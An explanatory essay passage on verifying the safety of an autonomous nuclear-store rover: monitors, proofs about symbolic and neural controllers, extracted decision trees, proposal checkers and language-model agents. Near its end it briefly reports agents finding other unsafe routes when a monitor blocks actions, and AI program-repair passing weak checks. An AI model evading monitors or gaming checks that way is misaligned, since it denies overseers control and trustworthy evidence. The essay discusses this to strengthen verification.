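| The rover slides on a wet floor | no help | brakes, but perhaps too late | protects the drums |
| The monitor's laser gives false readings | still rules out the command | no help | protects the drums |
| Someone removes the rail | still rules out the command | stops the rover in time | no help |

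Hobbs and colleagues advise against run time assurance if developers can verify the main controller exhaustively, because a monitor adds cost, complexity and more parts that can fail. But Luckcuck recommends combining a monitor with a proof about the decision component. Luckcuck's advice seems better for the corridor, because the proof covers every command the program can issue but doesn't account for a misplaced rover or a wet floor. A monitor would be redundant only if developers had also verified how the rover moves and could rely on the premises of that proof.

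A rover with a monitor still needs the proof, mainly because the monitor will sometimes fail and the proof reduces how often the rover depends on it. Suppose the monitor misses one attempted crossing in 1,000. If a faulty program attempts ten crossings a day, the rover will cross about once every 100 days. If the program never chooses to cross and the only attempts are accidental, say one a month, the rover will cross about once every 83 years.

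These invented figures depend on the assumption that the cause of the accident doesn't also impair the monitor. A wet floor breaks this assumption because it can both make the rover slide towards the barrier and lengthen its braking distance. The rail doesn't depend on the floor's grip, which is a good reason to keep it as a backup to the other two safeguards. Where a rail isn't possible, such as along the edge of a high-radiation area that the rover must be able to enter in an emergency, developers need to allow for a wet floor when they set the rover's speed and the monitor's margin.

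## Whether learned decision methods must be avoided

A monitor or a rail protects the drums whatever kind of program makes the rover's decisions. Only the proof restricts how developers may build that program, so the case for symbolic AI rests on the proof. Luckcuck's reasoning has four steps:

1. Developers can prove in advance that a program never chooses to cross a barrier only if they can describe the barrier in terms of the program's inputs and commands, and can check every choice it could make.
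2. Symbolic programs make this possible.
3. Learned decision methods do not, or they make it much harder.
4. Where developers want such a proof, symbolic programs should therefore make the executive decisions, and learning should be confined to tasks such as vision.

Step 3 leaves open whether learned methods rule out such a proof or only make it harder. If they rule it out, a developer who wants a proof must avoid them. If they only make it harder, the developer has a reason to avoid them, but a large enough gain in performance could outweigh it. Luckcuck claims only that learned methods are harder to inspect, so that their decisions are "less amenable to verification".

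The white paper *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* takes a similar line. Three of its six authors worked for the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates Britain's nuclear sites. Luckcuck, Fisher and colleagues (2021) recommend that developers use opaque statistical AI methods only "where they are necessary". They compare the choice to picking a programming language for a safety-critical system, where ease of verification should be a key factor. They also point out that people can sometimes express what a machine has learned as clear rules and analyse those rules in traditional ways. They therefore object to opaque components, whether or not learning produced them.

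This preference predates both papers. In 2019, nuclear operators, researchers and six ONR participants met to discuss autonomous robots. Luckcuck (2019), in *Workshop Report*, concluded that safety-critical systems should "arguably" use the most predictable and analysable techniques for their autonomous components. But most of the operators, by default, made no safety claims about software and assumed that it would fail. An operator who follows that policy gains nothing from a proof about a symbolic program, because the safety argument relies entirely on fences and interlocks. The choice between symbolic and learned decisions matters for safety only when someone wants to rely on the software.

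### The nuclear regulator's position

ONR has been more open to learned AI in its recent publications than the white paper might suggest. In September 2025, it received more than £260,000 for a seven-month project with industry on AI that interprets images and classifies data (ONR, 2025). *Regulatory sandboxing* (ONR, 2026) describes the two applications, one that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds and one that helps to characterise and sort radioactive waste. In both, developers train the model on labelled examples and then freeze it. ONR found no fundamental reason these designs would be incompatible with existing regulation, but it stresses that the report is not a formal regulatory position.

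These results provide little evidence about executive decisions, because neither model decides where a robot goes, but the sorting system is still a useful example. Its vision model currently detects about 80% of the items it should, while the existing manual process has never sent an item to the wrong place. The developers therefore plan to have a separate gamma detector, which uses no AI, verify the radioactivity of the items the model picks out.

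ONR is more cautious about applications where a failure would have serious consequences. According to ONR, research it commissioned has so far found no suitable way to assure the safety of AI in such cases. However, it now sees indications that a suitable architecture could make some systems containing AI demonstrably safe enough. In *Artificial intelligence*, on its website, ONR promises to encourage the use of AI on nuclear sites and to work on demonstrating safety in higher-stakes applications.

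The commissioned research includes *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), by the consultancy Adelard. It rates AI that only informs or advises people as low risk, AI with limited control as medium risk, and fully autonomous AI as high risk. It recommends developing methods for limited control before tackling full autonomy. For safety-critical uses, it expects that models people can explain will be favoured over models that learn better, because assurance techniques are immature.

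In practice, this comes close to Luckcuck's advice, but the reason is a lack of evidence about learned AI, which could change. ONR also expects operators to compare an AI system with the alternatives and show that its risks are proportionate, and this may matter more for the corridor. Five readable plans are enough to patrol it, so an operator would find it hard to justify an opaque network. The same comparison might favour a network for a task that nobody can describe in rules.

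### How to prove something about a neural network

A common kind of neural network consists of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. Training determines the weights and constants. After training, the network is a fixed formula, and a solver can calculate its outputs over a whole range of inputs.

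Suppose the corridor's squares are a metre long and developers have trained a tiny network to decide whether the rover drives forward a metre or waits. Its inputs are the rover's position p, in metres, and a number b between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely it is that something is behind the rover. The network has two units, h₁ and h₂, and produces a score s:

h₁ = max(0, p + b − 1)

h₂ = max(0, p − b)

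s = 2.4 − h₁ − h₂

The rover drives forward if s is positive and waits otherwise. The barrier is at the 3-metre mark, so s must not be positive anywhere between 2 and 3 metres, whatever the value of b.

A tester could try thousands of combinations of p and b without covering them all. A solver works with bounds instead. If p is at least 2 and b is between 0 and 1, then h₁ is at least 2 + 0 − 1 = 1, and h₂ is at least 2 − 1 = 1. The score is therefore at most 2.4 − 1 − 1 = 0.4. This proves nothing, because the bound is positive. But the bound is also too pessimistic: h₁ reaches its minimum only when b is 0, and h₂ only when b is 1. The solver therefore splits the range of b in two and tries again:

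| Range of b | Smallest h₁ | Smallest h₂ | Upper bound on s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1.5 | 1 | −0.1 |

Both bounds are negative, so the network never sends the rover across the barrier from this region. If either were still positive, the solver would keep splitting until it completed the proof or found inputs that produce a positive score.

Exact methods use the fact that each unit either outputs zero or passes on its total. Once the solver fixes which units do which, the network becomes a linear formula, which is easy to analyse. Two units give at most four cases, but 300 units could give 2<sup>300</sup>, a number with 91 digits. Solvers are practical only because they can rule out huge numbers of cases at once.

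The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid other aircraft. An early version looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, so engineers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in a few megabytes. Each network has 300 units and five inputs, which include the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that 42 of these networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead, within a certain range of distances, and approaching.

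This shows that some learned decision methods allow a proof in advance, because the property concerns what a learned component chooses and the proof covers every input in the stated range. Solvers have improved since then. An annual competition, VNN-COMP, has compared them since 2020, and its test problems have included image classifiers with more than 100 million weights. For those classifiers, however, the solvers only have to prove that small changes to a particular picture do not change its label.

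### What remains hard

The ACAS Xu result concerns one piece of advice at a time. Whether two aircraft stay apart depends on a whole sequence of advice, because each turn changes the network's next inputs. Bak and Tran (2022) analysed such sequences in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They found collisions even when assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice instantly, and an intruder that flies straight. The networks could therefore satisfy sensible rules about single pieces of advice and still fail to prevent collisions. A symbolic program could fail in the same way, since the head-on rule that Webster and colleagues checked also did not cover whether the aircraft would miss each other.

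Proofs about whole sequences have succeeded for small systems, such as a simulated cruise control. They become difficult over long periods because the solver overestimates the range of possible states at each step, and these overestimates accumulate. Suppose the rover's position is uncertain by 10 centimetres and each step makes the calculated range 10% wider than it should be. After 50 steps, the range has grown by a factor of 1.1<sup>50</sup>, or about 117, to nearly 12 metres. That is longer than the corridor, so the solver can't rule out a crossing even if the real rover never comes close to one.

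The proof about the tiny network was possible because one of its inputs was the rover's position, so "between 2 and 3 metres" was easy to state. A network that chooses moves directly from a camera image has no such input. A greyscale image of 640 by 480 pixels consists of 307,200 numbers, and it is very hard to write a formula that picks out exactly the images a camera could take within a metre of the barrier. Developers can check that a network gives look-alike images the same label, but this covers only images close to the ones they thought to check, so it gives no assurance about a corner of the store that nobody photographed.

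Reading a large network's rules directly from its weights would require a complete account of its mechanisms, which has so far been difficult to obtain. A tool that reveals only part of what happens inside a model can't prove that the model will never choose to cross, though it might show that the model is about to do so.

A solver doesn't need a complete account of this kind. The proof about the tiny network didn't depend on why training produced those particular weights. But bounds become looser and splitting takes longer as networks grow, so developers currently have neither a readable explanation of the largest models nor a proof about them that covers all inputs.

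### Turning a learned policy into rules

The tiny network turns out to follow a very simple rule. From 1 metre onwards, neither unit's total is ever negative, so

s = 2.4 − (p + b − 1) − (p − b) = 3.4 − 2p.

This is positive only if p is less than 1.7. Below 1 metre, h₁ and h₂ never add up to more than 1, so s is always at least 1.4. The network is therefore equivalent to the rule "Drive forward if the position is less than 1.7 metres, and otherwise wait." The rule shows that b makes no difference, which is hard to see from the weights.

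Larger networks seldom reduce to anything this simple, but developers can train a decision tree to imitate them. A decision tree is a series of questions, such as "Is the position less than 1.7 metres?", in which each answer leads either to another question or to a move. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) describe a method for this in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. Roughly, it repeats these steps:

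1. Let the current tree make the decisions for a while, and record the situations that arise.
2. Look up what the network would do in each of them.
3. Train a new tree on all the recorded situations, giving more weight to those where a wrong move would be costly.

Recording what happens while the tree is in control matters because the tree's mistakes can lead to situations the network would have avoided. Bastani and colleagues proved that one of their trees never loses a simplified version of the video game Pong, and that another keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. The trees performed as well as the networks they imitated.

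The proof applies to the tree, so the rover has to run the tree. The tree need not copy the network perfectly, because the verifier finds any imitation error that would send the rover across the barrier before the rover starts work, and any other error only reduces performance. Such a tree is symbolic AI by any reasonable definition, although no person wrote its rules. A developer who avoided learned methods altogether could not use one.

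The networks in these examples received positions and speeds. Extracting a decision tree does not help when the input is a camera image, because the tree would test the brightness of individual pixels, and the developers still can't describe the barrier in those terms. A tree may also need so many branches to match a complex network that nobody can read it, though a program may still be able to check it.

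### Letting a model propose moves

A large model can also help make executive decisions without making the final choice. In the corridor, a neural network could propose "forward", "back" or "wait", and a short symbolic program, the checker, could accept or replace the proposal. The checker replaces "forward" with "wait" in square 2, where moving forward would cross the barrier, and "back" with "wait" in square 0, where moving back would take the rover off its map. It accepts all other proposals.

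To verify this design, developers can treat the network as they do the sensors, letting the model checker try every proposal the network could make instead of modeling how it works. The corridor's 12 belief states and three proposals give 36 cases. The checker changes the proposal in eight of them, and none of the 36 leads to move_to(3). The proof doesn't depend on the network's choices, so it remains valid if developers retrain or replace the network.

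The result concerns the decision component as a whole and is the kind of static proof that Luckcuck's first recipe requires. His second recipe already contains the basic idea, since it pairs each learned component with a "governor" that keeps its output within safe limits. It also keeps learned components away from both executive control and the motors. In Luckcuck's example, a driverless car's classifier can't tell whether a person pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist. If it takes too long, the governor makes the car slow down and prepare to stop. For fully autonomous systems that have a safe state to fall back on, Adelard similarly suggests using a decision tree or a set of rules to cross-check a deep network's decisions.

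A shield does this for one command at a time, but a checker that receives a complete plan can reject a whole route before the rover sets off. In the waste store, it could reject a route between two permitted waypoints that passes too close to a drum, then request another from the model.

### Evidence from language-model agents

Researchers are now trying similar designs on language-model agents, in which a large language model chooses each action, such as which software tool to call. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safety rules for such agents. It found no system that gives a formally grounded guarantee for a whole task. Run-time monitoring is the most mature approach, but it covers only single steps or short sequences. In one study of household agents, it reduced unsafe actions by about 65%, whereas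 an inspector wants assurance that they never happen.

Blocking unsafe actions may not be enough. In another study, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents that carry out transactions with software tools. The agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. Dantas and colleagues call this the "verifier tax".

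If the corridor rover's network kept proposing "forward" in square 2, the rover would wait there forever, safe but useless. But the network could not find another unsafe route, because the rover has only three moves and the checker covers all of them. An agent that can run any command on a computer may have countless ways to cause the same harm, so a list of forbidden commands is likely to have gaps. Developers who want a proof should keep the set of possible actions small, or list the permitted actions instead of the forbidden ones.

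Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, explains why it is so hard to prove things about an agent's own plans. Conventional autonomous software follows a policy that its developers fixed before deployment, but the agents Foster describes work out a course of action only after they receive a goal, so the plan doesn't exist when the developers run their checks. Foster also notes that the agent can still act only within its available actions and permissions. Developers can fix those limits beforehand and prove things about them.

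The rule the checker applies also has to be right. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which language models translated ordinary English into PDDL, a formal language for describing planning problems. Only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the intended meaning. A checker that relied on such translations would often enforce the wrong rule, and a proof about it would give false confidence. This is a serious problem for an agent that receives new instructions every day, but much less so for the waste store, where people can write the rule about the drums once and review it carefully.

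This evidence is still limited. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of seven of their nine main findings as very low because each depends on only one or two studies in narrow domains. The figure for the verifier tax comes from a single study and could be very different in other settings.

### Decision programs written by AI

A language model can also write the decision program instead of making the decisions itself. *Agentic Intelligence for the Physical World* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a spectrum of ways language models direct robots. SayCan is at one end, where the model helps choose one skill at a time from a fixed menu while the robot works. Code as Policies is at the other end, where the model writes a Python program that makes those choices when it runs. People can store, inspect and correct that program, and compare it with earlier versions.

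For a proof in advance, this difference matters more than whether a person or a model did the work. If a language model had written the five corridor plans, AJPF would check the same 12 belief states and return the same result, because the search does not depend on who wrote the plans. If the model had written the faulty version of Plan 1, AJPF would return the run that leads to move_to(3), and the model could use that run to correct the plan.

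Feedback of this kind is valuable. Li and colleagues describe ASPIRE, a system in which a coding agent writes and repairs programs for a robot arm. A library of earlier solutions and a tool that records and replays what happened raised its average success rate on one benchmark from 14% to 62%. Searching over many variants of the programs added another 10 percentage points.

But success on a benchmark is not a proof, and physical results are difficult to judge. A test of 13 systems that use vision-language models to judge whether a robot arm has succeeded found that the best had a balanced accuracy of only 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5. Li and colleagues conclude that writing programs is becoming easier, while getting trustworthy evidence about what they do remains hard. A barrier is one of the easier cases, since a model checker can check the commands conclusively without physical trials.

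Automatic repair creates a new risk, because an AI that keeps revising a program until it passes a check will also find programs that pass because the check is weak. The rover that only waits satisfies □¬A move_to(3). So does a program that never updates its position belief and keeps issuing move_to(1) as a result, even as the rover drives into square 3. People should therefore write or at least review the formulas, include a progress property, and prevent the AI from changing any of them. They should also make sure that the program's position updates match its commands, because the proof depends on those updates.

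A proof doesn't cover plans that an AI rewrites afterwards or rules that Soar adds with experience. Luckcuck, Fisher and colleagues advise against systems that keep learning after deployment unless absolutely necessary.

### The costs of insisting on rules

Some executive decisions are hard to put into rules. The rover might have to choose the order in which to inspect 500 drums, given their ages, past radiation readings and its battery charge. A learned method could well find better routes than a programmer's rules. If a checker rejects every route that comes too close to a drum, replacing the learned method with rules would make the inspections less efficient without making the drums any safer.

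Rules don't always perform worse, however. Li and colleagues compared studies of robots that run explicit programs with studies of robots that use a single network from camera to motor. The programs performed better when the structure of a task changed, and in several settings with long tasks or additional constraints. Many of these programs call learned components to recognise or grasp objects, so the results support combining rules with learning more than they support using rules alone.

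Explicit rules can also be hard for people to understand. Anyone could look up the score for each manoeuvre in the original ACAS Xu table, but nobody could read its 2 gigabytes of entries and say whether the system was safe. A program can search such a table exhaustively, which is enough for a proof, but an engineer learns very little from it about why the system prefers a left turn. Step 1 of the argument requires only that the decision method be easy for a machine to check, even if it is hard for people to read. People still need to be able to read the property that the machine checks.

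Confining learning to vision also leaves its faults in the reports that the symbolic program acts on. Luckcuck lists three typical faults: a model may fit its training data too closely, encounter a rare event that the data did not contain, or exploit a badly written reward. A proof about the component that chooses moves will reveal any such faults in that component that lead across the barrier, but it will not reveal faults in the vision software.

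### Who has the final say

Developers who want a proof can use learned methods, but they have to be careful about which component has final control over commands that could take the robot across the barrier. They must be able to state where the barrier is in terms of that component's inputs, and the component must be simple enough for a tool to check over all those inputs. If the component changes, they must repeat the check.

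Handwritten plans usually meet these conditions, as do a decision tree extracted from a network, a program written by a language model, and a small checker that reviews a larger model's proposals. Even a neural network can meet them if it is small and receives the rover's position as an input. A large model that turns camera images directly into wheel commands currently does not, and neither does a language-model agent that can run any command. If the inspector wants a proof that the rover never chooses to approach a drum, developers have to keep such models from making the final decision, but can still use the models to suggest routes.

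There is little reason to use a learned method for the corridor. Writing five plans takes less work than training a network, and both people and model checkers can examine the plans. The choice is harder when rules perform noticeably worse than a learned model. In that case, a checker lets developers keep most of the model's performance if the model usually proposes moves that the checker can accept.
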